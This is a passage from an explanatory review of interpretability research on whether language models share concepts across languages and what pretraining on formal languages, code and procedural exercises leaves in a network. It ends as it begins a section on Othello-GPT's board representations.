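Copying the state in the middle range of layers made the model output "limone", Italian for "lemon", which was not the correct answer to either prompt. The copied state already specified Italian but not yet the concept "book", so the later layers took "lemon" from the French word and wrote it in Italian. The model therefore determines the output language several layers before the concept reaches the last token.

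That order doesn't show that the concept is independent of the input language. After settling on Italian, the model could still use one route from German to Italian and another from French to Italian. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues collected the hidden states at the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged them, and put the average in place of "lemon". If each state is a sum of a concept part and a language part, then

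average state = concept + average of the five language parts

and the concept survives. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a blur that no single route can handle. The model translated the average into Chinese correctly, and with a higher probability than it gave when they used a single source language. Six other models, including Llama 2 70B, also improved.

Averaging over several prompts in the same languages brought no improvement, so the benefit came from combining languages. A likely reason is that words are ambiguous in different ways in different languages. For example, the German "Schloss" can mean "castle" or "lock", and averaging its representation with those of words that mean only "castle" would make the intended meaning clearer.

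The experiment is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use a separate route for each pair of languages, but it doesn't show whether the concepts Llama uses are language-neutral or English. Averaging would also do no harm if Llama turned all five words into an internal English "book".

### Opposites in English, French and Chinese

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" when asked in English, French and Chinese. They divide the computation into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and a language.

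When a model is prompted for the opposite of "small", "petit" or "小", early features represent smallness at that word. At the last token, antonym features become active in the middle layers, and the two groups together lead to features for largeness. Both groups respond to text in many languages. Other features detect the language of the prompt, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French, and help select the word for "large" in that language.

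Of the 27 features in the parts that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits, so the circuits are similar but not identical. The method also only partly explains the step from smallness to largeness, because the antonym features seem to work by changing attention patterns, which it can't trace.

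They then swapped each part in turn.

| Part | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features replaced with synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Smallness replaced with heat, also from an English prompt | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Early language features replaced with those of another language | The same answer in the new language |

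The swaps show that the model can use parts taken from an English prompt inside a French or Chinese one. But replacing the operation required amplifying features to as much as six times their natural strength, and the answer changed only at about four times. Amplifying features that much can force an output that the model would not normally produce in the same way. The threshold was about the same in all three languages, which is reassuring because English-specific features would probably need more amplification in French and Chinese.

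However, the features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

The original disagreement is therefore partly about wording. If the same features respond to "small", "petit" and "小", calling them English or neutral adds little. In Claude, as in the toy example above, these features lead more easily to English words than to words in other languages, and researchers can measure how large that difference is.

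### Grammar that English barely has

Gender is a useful test of whether features shared across languages are really English features, because English marks it on little more than pronouns such as "he" and "she". Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that represent gender, number, tense and other grammatical properties in 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Llama 3 8B and of Aya 23 8B, a model designed for those languages. For each language and property, they trained a probe and found the 32 features that influenced it most.

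The overlap between languages reached 50% for some properties. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. This is evidence against the strict version of the English reading, because such a feature would be of little use in a model with only English concepts. The overlap was about as large in Llama, which Meta trained mostly on English, as in Aya, whose training data was more balanced.

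Brinkmann and colleagues tested how much the probes relied on shared features by deleting every feature that was influential in at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these features caused most of this drop, lowering accuracy to 64%.

But Brinkmann and colleagues found that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote, so they also changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed only the tense, number or gender of the translation. In other cases it failed or produced nonsense, and they had to tune the strength of the change for each property and language. The autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, so they may have missed features specific to smaller languages.

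### Does steering work best in English?

Schut and colleagues make the strongest case for the view that models work internally in English. They had four large models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared first in the logit lens. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, for example, the nouns for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not. In Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared first was 71% for Gemma 2 27B, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 41% for Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual of the four.

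The absence of English precursors for small grammatical words is weak evidence that their representations are specific to each language. The French word "du" means "of the", so there is no single English equivalent that the lens could show. Languages can also share a grammatical feature that doesn't resemble any English word, and the gender feature is probably an example. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their findings conflict with those of Brinkmann and colleagues, and suggest that a model may encode a concept in one form and use another when it writes.

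Their other main argument comes from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to push its output in some direction. A vector for love, for instance, could be

v = h("love") − h("hate")

where h is a hidden state. Schut and colleagues built such vectors from example sentences in each language, and counted how often the model then wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. English vectors worked best even when the model was writing in another language, and better than vectors from that language. If the representation were universal, they argue, the source language shouldn't matter.

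That conclusion assumes that the vectors from each language estimate the direction equally well. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers estimated a direction for sentiment from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They split the topics in half, computed a direction from each half, and measured the cosine between the two directions. They tested AfroLlama, a model for African languages, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 4. The table shows the range across the four models.

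| Language | Tokens per word | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|
| English | about 1.1 | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Hausa | 1.8 to 2.0 | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| Yoruba | 2.6 to 3.0 | 0.10 to 0.40 |

If the errors in the two halves are independent, this agreement is roughly the square of the cosine between each half's estimate and the true direction. An agreement of 0.81 implies a cosine of 0.9, and 0.25 implies 0.5. So even if English and Yoruba shared exactly the same sentiment direction, a steering vector estimated from Yoruba would be much further from it, and the English vector would work better.

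French and German are far better represented in training data than Yoruba, so differences in vector reliability would have a smaller effect on Schut and colleagues' results, but the English advantage they found was also smaller. Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3 using only the words for "good" and "bad", and found that English words worked about as well on Spanish and Chinese text as words in those languages. Comparing English with another language using equally reliable vectors would show whether any advantage remains.

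Like Ghosh and Jyothi, Said and colleagues can't separate the tokeniser's effect from that of the amount of training text, so they don't attribute the unstable directions to the tokeniser. Three different people wrote the messages for each language, but differences in what they chose to write probably don't fully explain the instability, because human translations of the English messages mostly gave even lower agreement than the Hausa and Yoruba originals.

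A model may still represent a concept when agreement is low. In the smallest Gemma model, the two Yoruba halves agreed at only 0.10, yet a probe on the same layer identified the sentiment 62.5% of the time. The three languages ranked in the same order in all 77 comparisons that Said and colleagues could complete, but the comparisons reused the same messages.

### Separating the language from its script

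Chinese differs from English in its words, grammar and script, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. A larger comparison by Lindsey and colleagues provides some evidence. For each layer, they measured the overlap between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation. The overlap was low in the first and last layers, where the model reads and writes particular tokens, and higher in the layers between. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and this increase was largest for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, the pairs with different scripts.

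A shared alphabet seems to help a small model more than a large one. But English and French also have many related words, so the small model may have benefited from those instead.

The result also casts doubt on one of Schut and colleagues' interpretations. They found English words less often in Llama 3.1 70B than in the models they class as smaller, and suggest that larger models have room for more language-specific representations. But the larger model's concepts could just as well be shared across languages and less closely tied to English, as in BLOOM.

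Comparing two scripts for the same language would be a cleaner test than comparing different languages. Serbian, for example, is written in both Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, which correspond almost letter for letter. An experimenter could average or exchange the hidden states of the two spellings, as Dumas and colleagues did with different languages. Any remaining difference would come from the script, its tokens and the kinds of text in which people use it.

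Research on transfer between languages suggests that script matters. *Parallel Tokenizers* (Al Kautsar and Koto, 2025) cites 2021 work by Benjamin Muller and colleagues, who found that some languages gained little from better-resourced ones, largely because they are written in different scripts. Wendler and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jaavid Aktar Husain and colleagues, who found that using text converted to the Latin alphabet, together with English, was an efficient way to improve models in languages with other scripts. Romanising a text doesn't change its words or grammar, so this is evidence that notation has an effect. It doesn't show whether the benefit comes from shared letters or from better segmentation, because a tokeniser trained mostly on English also tends to split romanised words into fewer pieces.

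The way words are split into tokens may explain part of the apparent detour through English. Wendler and colleagues also asked Llama 2 to repeat a word. With Chinese words, all of which were single tokens, the Chinese token's probability in the logit lens rose at least as fast as the English one's. In the other languages, English rose first, but only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens. When a word takes several tokens, researchers have to track its first fragment in the logit lens. Many unrelated words begin with the same fragment, so its output vector can't lie as close to one concept as the vector of a complete English word does. Token splitting can't explain the whole detour, because the detour also occurred with single-token Chinese words when the task involved meaning.

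### Are shared tokens necessary?

The antonym experiment shows that two languages can use the same features even when their prompts share no tokens. Shared tokens may still have played a part in training. Chinese web pages contain Arabic numerals, Latin names and English phrases, and any of these could be a starting point for aligning the two languages.

An artificial language can remove those links. Brinkmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schäfer and colleagues trained small models on English and on a copy of English with the same content but different tokens. When training data was scarce, an unequal mix of the two led to better performance in both than an equal mix. Performance in the rarer language could hardly have improved with less text unless the model applied what it had learned from the more common one. This is good evidence that a model can transfer what it learns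 between languages without shared tokens, though real languages never correspond so exactly. The result may also help explain why a model trained mostly on English does so well in other languages.

Tokenisers normally give "eat" in English and its Hausa translation, "ci", unrelated IDs. Al Kautsar and Koto built parallel tokenisers, in which each language has its own vocabulary but translations of the same word share an ID and therefore an embedding. They used Google Translate to translate the whole words in an English vocabulary, then filled the remaining places with tokens learned separately for each language. On average, 61% of the entries were aligned. An additional vector identifies the input language.

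They trained two models from scratch on Wikipedia text in 13 languages with relatively little training data, including Javanese, Hausa and Amharic. One model used a single ordinary tokeniser for all the languages, and the other used the parallel tokenisers. They then fine-tuned both models to classify sentiment, hate speech and emotions. The table shows average F1 scores for different amounts of fine-tuning data.

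| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary tokeniser | Parallel tokenisers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| 50% | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| 10% | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| 1% | 30.3 | 31.5 |

A gain of about one point is small, given that the model no longer had to learn that these words correspond. Some of the gain may also have other causes. The parallel tokenisers used 1.57 tokens per word on average, compared with 1.89 for the ordinary one, and the two models were pretrained with different learning rates. With all the fine-tuning data, the largest gain was 2.0 points, on a set of emotional texts in Ethiopian languages. The parallel tokenisers reduced the number of tokens especially strongly for the Ethiopian languages Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. With 10% of the data or less, however, the model with parallel tokenisers did slightly worse on the same set.

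One could isolate the effect of sharing IDs by keeping the parallel tokenisers' segmentation but giving each language its own IDs. If the scores stayed the same, the improvement would come from better segmentation. Ghosh and Jyothi found that random segmentation makes translated sentences harder to match, which suggests that segmentation matters here.

Shared tokens can also mislead a model, since the same string may have unrelated meanings in two languages. "Gift", for example, means "poison" in German. Al Kautsar and Koto cite Limisiewicz and colleagues, who show that similar spelling doesn't ensure similar meaning. They also cite Conneau and colleagues, who argue that languages support each other mainly because they share the network's parameters.

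### What stays specific to a language

Even if a model uses shared concepts, some of its components must differ between languages, if only to choose the right word at the end. Dumas and colleagues cite several studies that found both language-specific and shared neurons. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, changing a few language features in the final layers was enough to switch the output language. Lindsey and colleagues switched it by changing language features in the first few layers. These results are compatible because a model can detect the language early and use that information only when it chooses a word.

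The split between shared and language-specific processing may depend on the task. Constanza Fierro and colleagues studied how models recall facts in several languages. According to Schut and colleagues, that study found that models gather information about the subject in the same way across languages, but extract the answer in a way that depends on the language. Dumas and colleagues add that in fact recall, the concept and the output language became available in the opposite order from the one they had seen in their own work on translation.

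The choice of words also makes these experiments more likely to find shared representations. "Book", "lemon" and "small" have close equivalents in most languages, which the researchers needed to know which answer was right. Dumas and colleagues point out that they did not test words like "Waldeinsamkeit", German for the feeling of being alone in the woods. Brinkmann and colleagues note that grammar does not always match across languages either. Finnish has many more cases than German, and a noun can be masculine in one language while its translation is feminine in another. A model can reuse a general feature for gender in both languages, but it still has to learn each noun's gender from text in that language.

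## What does training on code or formal languages leave in the network?

The features that respond to "small", "petit" and "小" may be shared simply because the three words mean the same thing. A string of brackets, by contrast, has no meaning and shares almost no symbols with English. If a model learns English faster after training on brackets, it must have learned something about handling sequences that still applies when the notation changes completely.

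Researchers can't isolate this kind of learning with ordinary text, because almost every sentence combines facts, word meanings and grammar. They therefore use formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, and other data that a few lines of code can generate. This data contains no facts, and the researchers know exactly which rule the model has to learn.

### Sequences with rules but no meaning

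Suppose a sequence starts with "( [ {". In a nested bracket language, brackets must close in reverse order, as in "( [ { } ] )", so the only closing bracket that can come next is "}". In a crossing bracket language, every bracket must still close, but the pairs may overlap, as in "( [ { ] ) }", so any of the three can close next. Computer scientists call these languages k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck, where k is the number of kinds of bracket. If there are 64 kinds and the generating program opens a new bracket half the time, an ideal model would make the following predictions.

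| Next token | Nested (%) | Crossing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 64 opening brackets | 50 | 50 |
| } | 50 | 16.7 |
| ] | 0 | 16.7 |
| ) | 0 | 16.7 |

For nested brackets, the model has to look back past every completed pair to find the last bracket that is still open. For crossing brackets, it only needs a count for each kind:

open brackets = brackets opened so far − brackets closed so far

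A kind can close whenever its count is above zero. The symbols themselves don't matter, and any 64 pairs of tokens would do.

In other exercises, the model receives an input and a separator, and is scored only on what it writes after the separator. Sorting looks like "3 1 2 | 1 2 3", and removing duplicates looks like "1 2 2 | 1 2". The experiments also use Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which a row of zeros and ones changes step by step under a fixed rule. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

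### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 160 million parameters on a formal language and then on about 665 million tokens of English web text. The table shows average surprisal on new English text (lower is better) after the best amount of training on each formal language. It also shows accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

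| First stage | Surprisal on English (nats) | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2 |
| Strings repeated once | 3.792 | 71.4 |
| None | 3.780 | 71.0 |
| One kind of bracket | 3.760 | 71.7 |
| Extra English | 3.754 | 71.0 |
| 64 kinds, nested | 3.743 | 71.9 |
| 64 kinds, crossing | 3.741 | 71.8 |

Training first on crossing brackets lowered surprisal by 0.039 nats. The gain is small, but surprisal falls slowly late in training, so matching it takes a lot of extra text. In a larger run, a billion-parameter model that started with about 30 million tokens of brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the surprisal that an ordinary model reached after 1.63 billion, a reduction of 33%. The evidence on grammar is weaker, because the BLiMP gains in the table are all below one point and repeated runs without a first stage varied by about 1.1 points.

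The row for extra English suggests that much of the saving comes from something other than brackets. Hu and colleagues calculate that each step of the first stage replaces 7.15 steps of later English when it uses crossing brackets, and 6.65 when it uses extra English. We would expect an extra step of English to replace about one, so splitting the training into two stages probably helps by itself, perhaps because the learning rate starts low and rises again in the second stage. But random integers made the model worse, so the first stage has to contain something to learn. It is still surprising that brackets are at least as useful there as English.

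The model also learned more from the brackets than which tokens tend to appear next to each other. Hu and colleagues generated imitations that matched the crossing brackets' frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but dropped the rule that every bracket must close. Closer imitations helped more, but none helped as much as the real bracket language. Too much training on brackets was harmful, and the best amount was 500 steps for crossing brackets and about 1,000 for nested ones.

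To explain why some formal languages help more than others, Hu and colleagues propose that a useful one must have a hierarchical structure and a rule that transformers can learn in a form that works for strings of any length. According to the theory they use, crossing brackets meet the second condition because they only require counting brackets of each kind, but nested brackets of several kinds do not. Crossing brackets did reach their best result in half as many steps as nested ones. But the final surprisal was almost the same for both, and crossing brackets are a poor example of hierarchy. A simpler explanation, that practice at linking tokens over varying distances helps, fits the results about as well. Repeated strings also contain long-distance links, but the distance is the same for every token in a string.

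### Do the same attention heads stay in use?

The surprisal and BLiMP scores measure only performance, so Hu and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads. They searched for the half that mattered most for predicting crossing brackets. They then trained the model on English, kept those heads and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. The pruned model predicted English clearly better than models that kept a random half of the heads or the opposite half. It did worse than the full model, so English also depends on heads less important for brackets.

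This is good evidence that heads formed on the brackets stay in use, but they may not do the same job. A head that once found open brackets might now connect a verb to its subject, or it might do something unrelated, simply because it was already better developed than the other heads when the English training began. Removing the other heads damaged the model's judgments about word forms more than those about syntax and meaning, which suggests that the heads from the bracket stage mainly handle how words relate to each other. Comparing what an individual head attends to in brackets and in English would test this more directly.

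### Copying, sorting and cellular automata

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines which skills different exercises teach and where a network stores them. The same group extended the work in a longer paper, *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). Most of their test models had only two layers with four attention heads each. The researchers trained each model on one exercise and then on a different task. In the recall task, the model sees 30 marker-value pairs, then one of the markers again, and has to give its value.

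The table shows the accuracy on each task without a first exercise and with the best of the 13 that they tried.

| Task | No first exercise (%) | Best first exercise | Accuracy after it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3 | Nested brackets | 98.3 |
| Addition | 59.1 | Nested brackets | 87.8 |
| Addition, units digit first | 76.4 | Rule 110 | 91.1 |
| Multiplication | 42.7 | Merging two lists | 63.5 |
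| Sorting | 82.7 | Nested brackets | 98.7 |

Picking the best of 13 exercises exaggerates the gains somewhat. For addition with the units digit first, the result may be due to chance, since accuracy without a first exercise varied by about 23 points between runs. A poorly chosen exercise can also reduce accuracy, as when training first on copying lowered accuracy on sorting from 82.7% to 19.9%.

Both papers test which part of the network carries a skill by transferring only the attention heads or only the MLP neurons to the new model and initializing the rest randomly. These are the results for recall.

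| First exercise | Whole network (%) | MLP neurons only (%) | Attention heads only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 98.3 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| Stack memory | 55.2 | 7.1 | 98.9 |
| Reversing | 33.3 | 7.3 | 98.6 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 8.3 | 88.9 |
| Copying | 18.8 | 7.0 | 99.0 |

Copying a sequence and recalling the value that belongs to a marker require nearly the same operation. To continue "1 2 3 | 1", a model can find the earlier 1 and read the token after it, and it can look up a marker's value the same way. Attention heads copy information between positions, so it makes sense that they carry this skill. For nested brackets, however, neither the attention heads nor the rest of the network helps without the other.

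The figures probably overstate the harm done by transferring the MLP neurons. When Jiang and colleagues transferred the whole network, every token started with the same average embedding, but when they transferred only the attention heads, the embeddings were random, so each token's was different. This difference may explain part of the jump from 18.8% to 99.0% for copying. Identical embeddings can't have ruled out good performance, though, since the model trained on nested brackets started the same way and did very well.

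The parts can also come from different models. A network with attention heads from a model first trained to remove duplicates and MLP neurons from one first trained on Rule 110 averaged 89.3% on recall, sorting and the two kinds of addition, compared with 57.4% for a network without any such initial training.

### Is it only the size of the parameters?

Neural networks learn faster when their initial parameters have a suitable scale, so a first exercise might help just by changing that scale. To test this, both papers shuffle the trained parameters within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The table shows accuracy for the best model on each task, and the last column gives the share of the original gain that remains after shuffling.

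| Task | Trained parameters (%) | Shuffled (%) | Random start (%) | Gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.9 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 7 |
| Addition | 87.8 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 7 |
| Addition, units digit first | 90.1 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 47 |
| Sorting | 98.7 | 94.2 | 82.7 | 72 |

The control rules out scale as the main explanation for the gains in recall and ordinary addition, but scale may account for most of the gain in sorting. Jiang and colleagues treat sorting as the only exception. Addition with the units digit first looks like another, but its scores vary too much to be sure. Shinnick and colleagues also trained small models to predict the last token of passages from children's stories, and some of the benefit remained after shuffling there too.

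A second test in both papers adds random noise to the trained parameters. More noise usually lowered accuracy, but this result is harder to interpret because noise also changes the parameters' scale. With the most noise, accuracy on sorting fell to 37.9%, compared with 82.7% for a network that started from random parameters.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at what the attention heads do. A head's attention to the earlier tokens adds up to 1, and its entropy measures how widely that attention is spread:

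H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share that each token receives. In a model that had practised with a stack memory, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8 on the recall task, equivalent to dividing attention equally between about two tokens. The other three had about 3.0, equivalent to 20 tokens. Transferring only the three sharpest heads preserved the benefit. But when Jiang and colleagues forced three heads in an untrained model to become just as sharp, it did much worse. The benefit therefore depends on which tokens the heads attend to, and a narrow focus is not enough.

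### Less text for the same result

Larger models also benefit from these exercises. Jiang and colleagues trained models with about 124 million parameters first on short exercises and then on web text, program code or mathematics problems. They gave all the tokens new random embeddings between the two stages, so nothing learned about individual symbols could carry over. After 2.1 million tokens of exercises, a model needed 55% of the web text, or 67% of the code, to match a model trained without the exercises. For mathematics, it needed 86% after 10.4 million tokens of exercises. A model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 66% of the web text or 75% of the code. The exercises raised the larger model's BLiMP score from 73.2% to 75.5%, a clearer gain in grammar than the brackets had produced in the smaller Pythia models.

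The best part of the network to transfer depended on the text used in later training. For Java code without comments, transferring only the attention heads worked best. For English, transferring only the MLP neurons worked best, and it cut the web text needed from 55% to 42%. Transferring both worked best for code with comments and for mathematics problems written in words. The English result is hard to explain, because researchers usually associate MLP neurons with stored facts, and the exercises contain none.

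It also doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that English relies on attention heads from the bracket stage. The exercises were different, and Hu and colleagues left all the MLP neurons in place when they pruned heads, so their test couldn't show how much those neurons contributed.

Jiang and colleagues report the shuffling test only for the small models and the algorithmic tasks, not for web text, where it would matter most. Parameter scale could therefore still explain part of the savings on web text. In the Pythia experiments, training on random strings first did damage, which shows that not every first stage helps, but the random strings may have pushed the parameters towards a worse scale. Shuffling the transferred MLP neurons before training on English would settle whether scale contributes to the savings.

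### Adding code to the training text

Program code also has strict rules and many brackets, but unlike the exercises it has meaning, and developers already train on large amounts of it. Early evidence that code helps with other tasks came from comparing finished models. In 2024, Najoung Kim and colleagues reported that models trained on code are better at entity tracking, or following how the state of things changes through a text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of code. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so the two models differ in the amount of training as well as its content.

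Petty and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with models of 374 million parameters. In one series, every model saw 132 billion tokens, and code replaced between 0% and 90% of the English. In the other, every model saw 132 billion tokens of English, and code came on top:

total tokens = English tokens / (1 − share of code)

At 50% code, this doubles the training data to 264 billion tokens. They trained five models for each mixture, and measured only performance.

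Code helped most when the answer had to follow a formal notation. In one task, the model translates "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into

eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = \*cake(nmod.on = \*bed))

The hardest test sentences use familiar structures in new places. A phrase such as "on the bed" might describe only objects in the training sentences but describe the subject in a test sentence. On these test sentences, the trend lines for the two series predict that going from no code to all code would raise accuracy by 14.7 and 16.5 percentage points, so a mixture that is half code would gain about 7 or 8 points.

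In experiments by Petty and colleagues, training on code mainly made models better at giving each word the right role. The improvement didn't come from closing brackets more reliably, because the share of answers with balanced brackets hardly changed. Code also helped with arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. When code replaced some of the English, the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code.

Other abilities declined, including turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning of related words, understanding implied answers and recalling general knowledge. They declined even in the series where the amount of English stayed the same, so a shortage of English text can't fully explain the drop. A small model may not have the capacity to learn code and English equally well.

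Petty and colleagues conclude that code helps on balance across many tasks, but their statistics support a more limited claim. For multiple-choice tasks with a fixed total of training data, code made the results more varied and significantly improved the best quarter of the trends, but the average change was not significant. Code and English were also not fully separated, because programs contain English comments and web pages contain some code.

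### Damaging the structure or the meaning

Mixing experiments don't show which property of code is responsible. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate structure from meaning by altering 120,000 programming exercises with solutions in ten languages, then fine-tuning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version.

| Change | Before | After |
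|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | for char in input_string | for var_4 in var_1 |
| Nonsense keywords | if char not in vowels | garply i not in baz |
| Comments from other programs | # Process and print the result | // Queue for processing nodes |
| Pseudocode | if char not in vowels | IF not vowel THEN |

Across 3,331 experiments, damage to structure lowered performance more than damage to meaning, particularly on mathematics and code. Pseudocode and flowcharts could be as effective as real code while using fewer tokens. Even code with misleading content remained competitive as long as its surface patterns were regular. The programming language also had some effect, with Python helping more with reasoning in ordinary language and languages such as Java and Rust helping more with mathematics.

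The pseudocode results are the most relevant to notation because they suggest that much of the benefit doesn't depend on a programming language's exact symbols. But these experiments measure only performance, and every model had already been pretrained, which for these model families includes training on a lot of code. A model that has already learned what a loop is may recognise one in pseudocode and learn little about loops from it.

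Some of the changes also affect more than one property. Removing all the spaces and line breaks from a program damages its layout and gives the model unfamiliar tokens, so the loss may partly come from how the text is split into tokens. Waheed and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the solutions, produce many of the altered versions and grade the trained models' code, so models that imitate GPT-4o-mini's style could score higher.

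The amount of structure may matter as well. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) sorts code by length and by the complexity of its control flow, then fine-tunes models on sets of 8,087 examples. In 83% of its experiments, code from a suitable range of length or complexity led to better reasoning than a diverse mix. The strength of this evidence depends on how many ranges were tested. If five ranges were each compared with the mix and there were no real differences, at least one would beat it 83% of the time by chance.

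### English with impossible rules

The reverse test keeps English words but breaks the language's structure. Noam Chomsky and other linguists have argued that language models tell us little about human language because they would learn impossible languages, which no human community could speak, as easily as real ones. Kallini et al. (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training GPT-2 models on altered versions of English and measuring their perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

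Perplexity was highest when every sentence had a new random order. A fixed reordering was easier to learn, and shuffling within small windows was easier still. Reversed text was nearly as easy to learn as ordinary English, as was text with a marker for the verb's number placed a fixed distance after the verb. Ordinary English was the easiest within each group.

These gaps are evidence about the learner, because most of the altered languages contain the same information as English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) uses this point to motivate its comparison of real and shuffled languages. If a fixed rule reorders a sentence and can be undone, the new sentence is exactly as probable as the original. An ideal learner would have the same total surprisal for both, so a fixed reordering is close to a pure change of notation. The reordered text was harder for GPT-2 to learn, probably because words that belong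 together end up far apart. Reversal keeps neighbouring words together, which would explain why it makes learning only slightly harder.

Random reordering is different because no learner can predict the order. A sentence of n different tokens has n! possible orders, so shuffling can add as much as log(n!) nats of surprisal that training cannot remove. The poor result for random shuffling is therefore not evidence of a preference for human languages.

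Later papers disagree about what the other gaps mean. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) repeats the GPT-2 experiment with eight more languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and compares learning curves. It concludes that the models fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, argue that the gaps shrink as models grow. The table covers the changes they tested on all the models shown, and gives how much higher the perplexity was than for the matching version of ordinary English.

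| Change to English | GPT-2 (%) | Llama 3.2 1B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (%) | Qwen2.5 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random order each time | 83.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Fixed reordering | 58.3 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Tokens in even positions grouped apart from odd ones | 30.3 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Reversal of part of the sentence | 9.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
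| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The largest drop is between GPT-2 and the other models, but they differ in more than size. The Llama and Qwen models had already learned English from large amounts of text, and Jia and colleagues only fine-tuned them on the altered versions. A model that knows English can learn to decode scrambled English, which is easier than learning a scrambled language from scratch. Within each family, size made much less difference. For fixed reordering, the gap in the Qwen models stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only in the largest model.

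The perplexities are also suspiciously low. If a sentence contained ten different tokens in random order, even a model given an unordered list of those tokens would have a perplexity of at least 4.5, because the tenth root of 10! is 4.5. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.44 on randomly ordered sentences. The average probably includes many trivially predictable tokens, such as padding, or comes mostly from very short sentences. Either would make the gaps look smaller than they are.

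Jia and colleagues also switched off layers of the models and added noise to them. Adding noise did more damage in the lower layers, while switching layers off usually did more damage in the upper ones. They take this as evidence that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. But neither test identifies a representation of grammar or meaning, and noise in a low layer would probably do more damage whatever that layer represents, because the noise passes through every layer above.

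One of their comparisons shows how much it can matter whether a rule counts words or tokens. Perplexity in the 3-billion-parameter Llama rose by 13.2% when the verb's marker came four words after the verb, but by only 0.2% when it came four tokens after. The two rules look almost the same to a human reader, but a word can take several tokens, so to count words, the model has to identify which tokens start a new one.

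## Does a model trained on game moves compute the position on the board?

The rules of Othello and chess refer to a board that a list of moves never shows, whereas the rule for closing brackets refers only to brackets already in the string. A model that can tell from the moves what is on each square has therefore computed something its notation leaves out. Games also allow an unusually clear test. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) points out that chess has a fixed starting position and no chance or hidden information, so uncertainty about the position comes mainly from the need to combine the moves correctly.

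In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black plays C5, the disc on D5 turns black. That disc turns white again if White replies with C6 but stays black if White replies with C4, though neither list of moves includes D5.

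### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four filled at the start. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5, or that there is a board at all. The trained model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

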